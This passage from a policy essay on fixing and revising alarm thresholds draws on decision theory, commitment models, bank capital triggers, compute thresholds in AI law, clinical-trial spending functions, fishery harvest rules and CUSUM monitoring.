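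Underestimating the harm of a miss is more serious than overestimating it. If a miss is really 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the fixed threshold is too lax and leads to more than twice as much harm as treating every case as dangerous. Drift makes this much worse. Even someone who thought there was a 98% chance that a miss was only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% chance that it was 5,000 times as bad, should prefer the fixed threshold to the drifted criterion.

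An analyst with such doubts beforehand should include them in the calculation. If there is an 82% chance that a miss costs 50 and an 18% chance that it costs 500, the average cost of a miss is about 130. The best threshold for that average is 0.87, which costs 0.36 per case. A threshold of 0.19 and a criterion of 1.5 would each cost about 0.47.

The break-even figure is also based on unbound watchers drifting to 1.5 whether or not the model was right. If they could recognise an exaggerated estimate and move their threshold only then, they would always do at least as well as the fixed threshold. The argument for binding them therefore depends on how much they know that the person who wrote the rule did not.

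### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied a similar problem in saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) considers someone who decides today which savings choices to leave open for tomorrow. This person knows that by then they will have learned something relevant that nobody else can verify, such as how urgently they need money, but will also be tempted to spend too much.

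Let *c* be the amount spent, *k* the amount saved and θ the strength of the need. *U* and *W* measure the satisfaction from spending and saving. The person judges each choice differently on the two days:

- today: θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)
- tomorrow: θ*U*(*c*) + *bW*(*k*), where *b* is between 0 and 1

A smaller *b* means a stronger temptation. The person should keep every option open if they face no temptation, and commit to one plan if they have nothing to learn. Amador and colleagues find that when there is both temptation and something to learn, the best rule includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how likely needs of different sizes are, that minimum is the whole rule, so the person is free to save more but not less.

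This is because someone with a need of θ will spend tomorrow as if the need were θ/*b*. If θ/*b* is larger than any need that could arise, no real need could justify the spending, so forbidding it loses nothing. The best limit is somewhat stricter. It allows the amount that today's self would choose for the average need among the cases where the limit applies.

The condition is roughly that the likelihood of a need does not fall too steeply as needs get larger. When it fails, the person can do better than a plain limit by also forbidding some choices in the middle of the range. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov published a correction in 2013 showing that two of the paper's results were too strong. The best rule can sometimes include what economists call money burning, where a person may take a tempting option but must waste some resources to do so.

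Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for central banks. A central bank has private information about the economy, but is tempted to create surprise inflation because this briefly reduces unemployment. The best rule is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap gets tighter as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

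We can apply the same reasoning to alarms with another invented example. Suppose the right alarm level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the watcher can tell what it is in a given case. A drifted watcher always prefers a level that is too high by a fixed amount. The loss is the square of the distance between the level used and the right one. The table gives average losses in thousandths.

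| How far too high the watcher aims | Loss with no rule | Loss with one level fixed at 0.5 | Best upper limit | Loss with that upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 83 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 83 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 83 | 0.6 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 83 | 0.5 | 83 |

If the watcher has good information and has drifted only slightly, fixing the threshold at a single level does far more damage than the drift. An upper limit on the threshold is better because it prevents only the most delayed alarms. As drift increases, the best limit falls, until it leaves the watcher no useful freedom and works like a single fixed level.

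### Early alarms allowed, late ones forbidden

These results suggest that an organisation worried about complacency should fix the latest point at which people must raise the alarm, and let them raise it earlier whenever they see a reason. Reactor operators can already shut a reactor down by hand before any reading reaches its setpoint. On some wards, the rules let nurses call the emergency team because they are worried.

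This arrangement also provides some protection against a wrong model. Watchers who realise that the analyst underestimated the stakes can act sooner, though they have to put up with needless alarms if the analyst exaggerated them. In the worked example, underestimating the stakes cost more than exaggerating them. The fixed threshold cost 1.28 more per case than the best threshold when the true cost of a miss was 5,000, and 0.22 more when it was 50.

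The comparison with saving and inflation is loose because both models assume that the rule-writer knows how likely each situation is and how strong the temptation will be. They show how much freedom to leave for details the rule-writer expects to be missing, but not what to do if the rule-writer has misunderstood the danger itself, which is the more worrying possibility with an unprecedented threat.

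A tempted saver still knows how urgent the need is, but a watcher who has drifted may sincerely believe that a warning sign is harmless. The watcher's private information may therefore be wrong, as well as their preferences. Some watchers also drift towards raising too many alarms, as participants did in the experiments where they widened the category when targets were rare. A limit on late alarms does not prevent this, and early alarms do harm if the extra alarms cause alarm fatigue.

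The models also assume that each period's circumstances are independent of the last, but a danger that is real this year will probably still be real next year. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, study governments whose spending needs persist in this way, and find that the best rule then depends on past behaviour. A government that spends heavily now gets looser rules later. Loose rules do the most harm to a government whose needs are low, so the prospect of them discourages it from pretending its needs are high. A safety regulator is unlikely to threaten to relax its standards after bad behaviour, so this result probably has little practical use for alarms.

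Checking the watcher's information may be more practical. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. Someone who wants to exceed the limit by a large enough amount can request an audit and then take whatever action the verified facts justify. For an alarm, this would mean letting people wait longer only after an outsider has confirmed their reasons. The NRC does something similar when it agrees not to enforce a limit for a few days.

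### How often experts are right to overrule a rule

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of when to ignore a rule. A formula may correctly predict in most weeks that a certain man will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind the formula, though they are obvious to a person who sees one.

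Such exceptions exist, but experts seem to see too many of them. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas and found that the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in 6–16%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts who could see a formula's answer and overrule it still did worse than the formula alone.

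More recent studies have looked directly at decisions to overrule a test or algorithm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that tested job applicants. Managers who more often went against the test results hired people who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. The other 10% made better ones, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

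Useful private information therefore exists, but perhaps only a minority of decision-makers use it well. A court system can identify those who do by comparing their decisions with what defendants later did. An organisation guarding against a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so it can't easily tell which of its experts deserve more freedom.

This evidence supports fixed thresholds less strongly than it first appears to, because the formulas in most of these studies came from hundreds or thousands of past outcomes, whereas a threshold for an unprecedented danger rests on a threat model. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas giving every factor the same weight often beat experts too, but somebody still had to pick factors that were related to the outcome.

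The studies also provide little evidence about overruling a rule in only one direction. An expert who is too ready to dismiss alarms may still be worth listening to when they are worried and no alarm has sounded. The small Belgian study of nurses' intuition, described earlier, suggests this.

### Bank capital, a measure that moved too late

A threshold on the wrong measure can do more harm than one at the wrong level. If the evidence in the worked example were unrelated to danger, a threshold of 0.19 would trigger an alarm in 42% of both dangerous and safe cases. The average cost would be 3.30, more than three times the cost of treating every case as dangerous. US bank regulation provides a milder example, in which the measure was related to the danger but usually changed too late.

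In the 1980s, American regulators had wide discretion over how to treat weak banks and preferred to work with them informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reports that in about half of these cases, regulators' efforts did not raise the bank's capital or correct the underlying problem. In 37 cases, GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more strongly. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices.

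Congress created such a system later that year, called prompt corrective action, but based its mandatory triggers on capital. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everyone it owes, so it can absorb the bank's losses. A bank has to produce a recovery plan if its capital falls below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, or if it fails one of two similar tests. Restrictions increase as capital falls further. Once a bank's tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

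The system then had a long quiet period, including more than two years from June 2004 in which no bank failed. The financial crisis was its first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) follows banks from January 2006 to September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold and failed | 270 |
| Crossed the threshold and remained in trouble | 223 |
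| Crossed the threshold and dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Crossed the threshold and recovered | 30 |
| Failed without crossing the threshold | 25 |

If every failure that followed an alarm counts as a hit, the threshold caught 92% of failures. But all 270 of those failures caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, and the law was supposed to prevent or minimise such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without crossing the threshold. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that crossing the threshold before failing was associated with losses 1–3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

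Many of the hits came too late to be useful. Nearly half of the banks that failed after crossing the threshold failed within two quarters of crossing it. Only 30 of the 569 that crossed it had recovered by the end of the period. An earlier alarm would have caught more banks that could still be saved, along with more that did not need help. The regulators argued that the system was not designed for such a sudden economic decline, which is probably part of the explanation.

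A bank's capital reacts slowly because loans usually go bad before the losses reduce it. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at similar healthy banks. GAO combined several such indicators in a statistical model. In early 2008, the model's average estimate of the chance of failing within a year was 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule and 3% for healthy banks.

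Regulators also had good private information. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators were free to act before capital fell, but often waited. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. In a later group, the share was about 22%.

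Allowing early alarms is therefore not enough if the people responsible for raising them are reluctant to do so. The capital rule had some value as a last resort. Regulators told GAO that it helped state officials close failing banks despite strong pressure to keep them open, and that it encouraged banks to hold more capital. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately. It attributed the poor results to the rule's reliance on capital and to the severity of the downturn, so following the rule more strictly would not have solved the problem.

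Correcting the measure has proved difficult. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. In 2023 it told Congress that they had considered the idea but had not added any. By then Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had failed, although GAO found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth among similar banks was 33%.

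GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the two failures were expected to cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. Supervisors had identified problems at the banks years earlier but did not escalate their response in time. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring other triggers, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

Supervisors may now find it harder to make up for the missing triggers. In August 2026, two of the main bank regulators finalised a rule directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule raises the bar for formal criticism of a bank and leaves banks more responsible for managing their own risks (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). This may spare healthy banks some pointless criticism, but it also restricts early alarms while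 the mandatory alarm still depends on capital.

### Computing power in AI law

Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which AI models need special rules. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10²⁶.

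A developer can estimate training computation before training begins, and the result is much harder to reinterpret than that of a test of dangerous abilities. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, and a high threshold spares small developers the paperwork.

The computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁵ operations would require an eighth as many two years later. Their plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the reduction over two years could be between about 3-fold and 28-fold.

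A model can therefore be highly capable and still stay under the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers the model uses at each step) and each unit of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

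This is about a third of the European threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. It roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. Most of the improvement came from training that used comparatively little computation, and from letting the model work longer on each answer. A count of training operations leaves out the computation used to answer questions.

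The same threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it with models whose abilities are no longer unusual. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. No single number corrects both errors, as with the single oxygen scale in NEWS. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would catch more efficient models along with more ordinary ones.

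In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using computation as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and choosing safeguards based on other evidence. A mistake at the first stage then does less harm, because crossing the threshold leads only to more testing. The AI Act leaves some room for this, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

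A small model trained for one dangerous skill could still go unnoticed if nobody thought to examine it. The 2023 executive order tried to cover one such case by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

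## Rules for revising a threshold that are themselves fixed in advance

People can still revise a fixed threshold in light of experience, but only by a rule they agreed to before they knew what that experience would be. Such a rule is the main reply to the objection that fixing a threshold preserves its mistakes.

The rule has to specify which evidence counts, who judges it and when, and how far the threshold may move in each direction. For example, a hospital might have a team from another hospital compare the past year's oxygen readings with what happened to the patients every January. The team could then raise the 90% alarm limit as far as it liked but lower it by no more than one point. If the rule left the date open, the ward could ask for a review after a quiet month. A year without deaths might also seem like enough evidence if the rule did not define what counts.

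### Sharing out an error budget

Researchers who run a long clinical trial want to stop early if the treatment clearly works, but each time they check the results, they risk a false alarm, which is concluding that a useless treatment works. They usually accept a 5% chance of this, so they require a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a useless treatment would give such an extreme result less than 5% of the time. If they apply that standard at five evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

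Statisticians solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three sets of bounds for a trial with five looks. Pocock's bounds require a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's require one below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming bounds are extremely strict at first, when a few patients can swing the result, and relax to about 0.04 by the last look.

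In their original form, these methods required researchers to fix the number of looks beforehand. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the timing flexible by treating the 5% as a budget. Researchers choose a spending function, which says how much of the budget they may have used by the time a share *t* of the planned data has come in. A function that imitates the O'Brien–Fleming bounds, counting errors in both directions, is:

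budget spent by *t* = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*)]

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the one-sided version and a function that approximates Pocock's bounds. The table shows both for a trial with five looks at the data.

| Share of planned data | O'Brien–Fleming type: budget spent so far | O'Brien–Fleming type: p-value needed to stop | Pocock type: budget spent so far |
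|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 0.0008 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 0.007 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 0.022 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.042 | 5.0% |

At each look, statisticians set the bound so that a useless treatment's chance of crossing it for the first time equals the budget released since the previous look. If the second look comes at 50% of the data instead of 40%, the function has released 0.3% rather than 0.08%, and the bound becomes about 0.003. *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* describes a planned trial of antibiotics after stomach cancer surgery, which uses this bound for its one early look at 50% of the data. The researchers will recalculate the bound from the number of cases they have by then.

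The date of an interim look can move because the bound depends on how much data has arrived, not on the results. An early look gets a smaller share of the budget and therefore a stricter bound. The guarantee fails if the results influence the timing, for instance if a board sees an almost convincing result and schedules another look for a week later.

Researchers also have to choose the spending function before they see any results, because choosing it later could let them decide whether the trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under different functions. At the second look, the trial would have continued under the O'Brien–Fleming type but stopped as unlikely to succeed under the Pocock type.

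Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of clot removal for stroke patients that used a spending function to decide when to stop. The researchers planned to check the results at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. At the first check, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the stopping bound of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling patients. The estimated benefit barely changed when they added the patients who had joined in the meantime.

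The bounds in such trials usually guide an independent board rather than bind it. Ciolino and colleagues think this is right, because the board may know something the formula leaves out. But a board that departs from the bound is departing from a standard that everyone could see beforehand.

A safety organisation could use the same method to decide when a quiet period justifies relaxing a threshold. It would fix the total chance of wrongly relaxing the threshold over, say, ten years, and divide that chance among the annual reviews. This is a proposal, and it would work only where each review has enough data to calculate the probabilities.

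### Harvest rules and exceptional circumstances

Fisheries regulators set catch limits from uncertain surveys while fishing companies press for higher limits. Many regulators now agree in advance on a formula for setting the limits. Cefas' *Developing a Harvest Standard Specification* compares this to agreeing on the rules before playing a game.

To choose the formula, scientists simulate fish populations under different assumptions about births, deaths and survey errors, then test each candidate formula on them over simulated decades. The regulator adopts a formula that performs acceptably across the whole range of assumptions. Each new survey can then change the catch limit without anyone renegotiating the formula.

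The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which regulates fishing in international waters off eastern Canada, uses such a formula for Greenland halibut. The formula averages two calculations, one based on how plentiful the fish are and the other on whether they are increasing. The result may not change by more than 10% from year to year. The version NAFO (2024) adopted reacts twice as strongly to a falling trend as to a rising one.

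No simulation covers everything that could happen, so NAFO also adopted an "exceptional circumstances" clause. The clause applies if a survey is missing more than two results in five years, if more than two of the five surveys are missing for the latest year, or if the combined survey result falls outside the range containing 90% of the simulated results. It also applies if NAFO sets a catch limit that did not come from the formula. Scientists then decide whether to keep using the formula, review it or depart from it.

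NAFO had to use the clause straight away. By September 2024 a Spanish survey had missed three years in a row, according to NAFO's *Scientific Council Meeting* (2024), and the scientists declared exceptional circumstances. They checked how much the formula's past results would have changed without that survey, found a difference of less than 6%, and calculated the new limit from the other four:

(14,927 + 15,791)/2 × 0.963 = 14,791 tonnes

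The scientists had tuned the formula, including its factor of 0.963, to meet a long-term target for the stock. The exception therefore changed the inputs but let nobody negotiate the total.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has been similarly restrained. Its *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* states that its clause is not for "tinkering" with catch limits. In 2012, one of the commission's surveys gave a very low result, at the edge of the simulated range. The scientists recommended more research and left the limit alone, because the formula had coped with poor breeding years in simulation. Preece, Williams and Hillary (2021) report in *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances processes in the IOTC* that the commission's scientists had never used its guidance on changing a catch limit under the clause.

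People can still use an exception clause to waive the rule. Butterworth (2008) warned in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* that such clauses encourage the tinkering that the formula is meant to prevent. In South Africa's main fisheries, exceptional circumstances arose more often than predicted, probably because scientists had based the simulations on how the fish behaved in the past. They could have simulated a wider range of behaviour, but the resulting formula would have been more cautious and the industry less likely to accept it.

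Butterworth's template for South Africa, *Proposed Procedures for Deviating from OMP Output*, makes exceptions to the formula's output harder to obtain. Anyone who wants one must give written reasons and supply the data before the meeting. Anyone who proposes a better formula must show how it performs in the simulations the existing one passed. The existing formula normally stays in force during a review, so starting a review does not release anyone from it.

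It also helps to separate the people who declare an exception from those who benefit. ICCAT, which regulates the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery, requires its member governments to adopt the catch limit calculated by a formula unless its scientific committee identifies exceptional circumstances (ICCAT, 2023). A government that wants a larger catch than the formula allows therefore has to persuade the scientists first.

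A revision can also make a clause harder to trigger. Under NAFO's earlier clause, which ICCAT (2019) reproduces, two missing years of results from an important survey were enough to trigger it. In 2026 an important Canadian survey lacked results for 2021 and 2022, which would have triggered the old clause but did not trigger the new one. The change may be reasonable, since the simulations allowed for missing surveys. But anyone who counts exceptions to see whether a rule is working also needs to check whether the definition of an exception has changed.

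### Adding up weak evidence

NAFO's clause is good at catching one extreme result but may overlook many mild ones. In NAFO's *Report of the Scientific Council Meeting* (2026), scientists compared 15 survey results since 2023 with the ranges from two simulation models. The result was within the 95% range in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and they found no exceptional circumstances. Only 19 were within the 80% range, where about 24 would be expected. This may be chance, especially as each result is compared with both models, but a check for extreme results ignores this kind of evidence.

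The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such evidence. Each observation gets a score, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation suggests that something has changed and negative if it does not. The running total follows this rule:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a fixed bound. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results never builds up credit that would delay the next alarm. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives this as the reason a CUSUM detects a decline quickly even right after a series of successes. This protects a CUSUM against one form of criterion drift, in which people trust a system more the longer it has run without trouble.

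An organisation could use a CUSUM to monitor the threat model behind its threshold. Suppose an AI developer uses its threat model to make regular forecasts that should be right 90% of the time. Each might give the range in which the next model will score on a biology test. The developer wants to know if the failure rate has risen from one in ten to one in three. A failed forecast is 3.3 times as likely at the higher rate, and a successful one is 0.74 times as likely. If the developer takes the logarithms of these ratios and rescales them, a failure adds 4 points to the CUSUM and a success subtracts 1.

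| Bound | Average number of forecasts before a false alarm | Average number needed to detect the higher failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 184 | 13 |
| 14 points | 667 | 18 |

With a bound of 10, three failures set off the alarm, whether they come in a row or are separated by single successes. The developer would choose the bound by deciding beforehand how many false alarms it could tolerate. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, point out that the average wait for a false alarm is not enough to base this choice on, because many false alarms may come much sooner. In the example, the chance of a false alarm within the first 50 forecasts is nearly 25% with the lower bound and about 7% with the higher one.

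When the alarm sounds, the developer should review the threat model, but the CUSUM does not determine what the new threshold should be. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn babies in poor condition, found 27 cases in a year, compared with the 17 expected from the usual rate. It advises anyone investigating such a signal to check first that the data are accurate.

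The baseline must also stay fixed. Some monitoring systems compare the latest results with a reference period that moves forward with them. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that such a system can miss a change altogether, because eventually both sets of results come from after the change and look alike. People who judge each risk against what they have recently grown used to can miss changes in much the same way.

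A baseline can also need updating for good reasons. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests whether medical prediction models are fair to different patient groups, tried three bounds on 48 data streams, and none detected the change in every stream. It recommends setting the tolerated false-alarm rate in advance and recalibrating when the patient population changes. A revision rule could therefore name the events that require a new baseline, so that nobody changes the baseline merely because time has passed.

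England has used CUSUMs since 2007 to alert hospitals when deaths from a particular diagnosis or procedure are unusually high. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the alerts were critical in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, the site of a major hospital scandal. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that the risk of death fell after alerts, but estimated that one alert in five could be due to chance. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the alerts, since a hospital that has had an unusually bad run is likely to do better afterwards.

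### Easy to tighten, slow to loosen

Economic models of commitment suggest forbidding late alarms while leaving people free to raise early ones. A revision rule could likewise let staff tighten the threshold at once but require them to wait and get approval from outsiders before loosening it. NAFO's formula has a mild form of this asymmetry, since it cuts catches faster than it raises them. But there is no direct evidence that such a rule prevents criterion drift, so for alarm thresholds it remains a proposal.

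If a threshold can only be tightened, any error that tightens it is never reversed. In the earlier worked example, the best threshold was 0.19. Suppose ten annual reviews each estimate it again, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the organisation adopts an estimate only if it is lower than the current threshold. After ten years, the threshold will be about −0.58 on average, although the danger has not changed.

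| | Original threshold (0.19) | After ten one-way reviews (−0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, as a share of dangerous cases | 4% | 0.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of safe cases | 42% | 72% |
| Average cost per case | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The extra harm is moderate because misses do so much harm in this example, but it would be greater if the added false alarms caused alarm fatigue. One remedy is to let each tightening lapse after a year unless a reviewer confirms it with new evidence. Staff could still act on a worry immediately, and mistaken tightenings would not accumulate.

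Another design is to schedule reviews at a different time from the decisions that depend on them. CCSBT assesses its fish stock in depth every three years and reviews its catch-limit formula every six, but never in a year when it calculates a new limit. The people debating the formula are therefore not deciding at the same meeting how much they may catch next season. This separation is established practice in the fishery, though nobody has compared it with holding reviews and decisions together. AI developers have sometimes revised their frameworks within weeks of a decision about a model. For them, the schedule would apply only to loosening a threshold, so that they could tighten one immediately in response to an urgent danger.

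A more speculative proposal is to have a new team derive the threshold again from the threat model, the test data and the consequences of each type of error. The team would not be told about quiet years, recent incidents, close calls or pending decisions. If its threshold were much stricter than the one in use, the organisation would have to explain the difference.

The weakness of this approach is that recent incidents may provide information the old model lacked. The team could therefore revise the threshold first without the incidents and then with them, and record how much each stage moved it. The organisation would then know how much it had relied on recent incidents and could check whether they justified the change. There is no evidence yet that this would reduce drift.

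### When the evidence does not arrive

A revision rule can work only if the evidence it needs is available. NAFO's scientists once reported that they could not tell whether recent catches were an exceptional circumstance, because NAFO had no agreed catch estimates for 2011 and 2012. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the needed evidence could be missing indefinitely. If a rule tightens the threshold only after the first disaster, it has already failed. Counting each quiet year as evidence for loosening the threshold makes criterion drift part of the procedure.

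Precursors, events that can lead to a catastrophe, can supply some of the missing evidence because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose that, under a threat model, 1 exposure in 100 produces a precursor and 1 precursor in 10 becomes a catastrophe. If the model is right, 300 exposures will pass without a catastrophe 74% of the time, so the absence of one reveals little. But 300 exposures will pass without a precursor only 5% of the time, so if none appears, the model probably overstates the danger. If precursors appear as often as predicted, they support the 1 in 100 estimate but leave the 1 in 10 estimate largely untested.

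The NRC has studied precursors to reactor accidents since 1979. For each event at a plant, its analysts estimate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage, and they count it as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. For the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, they estimated about 6 in 1,000. These estimates depend on a model of how the event would have progressed, but they let regulators learn from plants where no accident happened.

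Under NAFO's clause, fisheries scientists monitor the number of four-year-old halibut, which are about a year from entering the fishery, because a shortage gives early warning of smaller stocks. In 2026, all the available surveys showed below-average numbers of fish born in 2021. The scientists decided to keep monitoring but not to declare an exception. The clause sets no numerical threshold for this indicator, so their criterion could drift without anyone breaking a rule.

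Near misses are harder to interpret because people can read them as evidence of either safety or danger. NASA's managers, for example, took the shuttle's damaged O-rings as reassurance. A revision rule should therefore specify in advance how each kind of near miss will count. Damage to a part designed to have none might always count towards tightening the threshold, even if the backup holds. The backup's success is some reassurance about the backup, but it does not excuse the failure of the first defence.

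Experiments, such as planted test cases and laboratory trials with novices, can produce evidence without waiting for events, though they cannot test the whole route to a catastrophe. A revision rule could list these experiments in advance, along with the results that would tighten or loosen the threshold, so that an ambiguous result does not start a new argument about what it means.

The rule must also specify what happens if no new evidence comes in. Butterworth describes an unusual provision in the International Whaling Commission's formula, under which catch limits start to fall after a certain period without a new survey of the whales and keep falling until one is done. An AI developer could similarly let permission to release models without extra safeguards expire unless it has recently repeated its tests. This too is only a proposal, but it would give people who want a looser threshold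 a reason to gather evidence.
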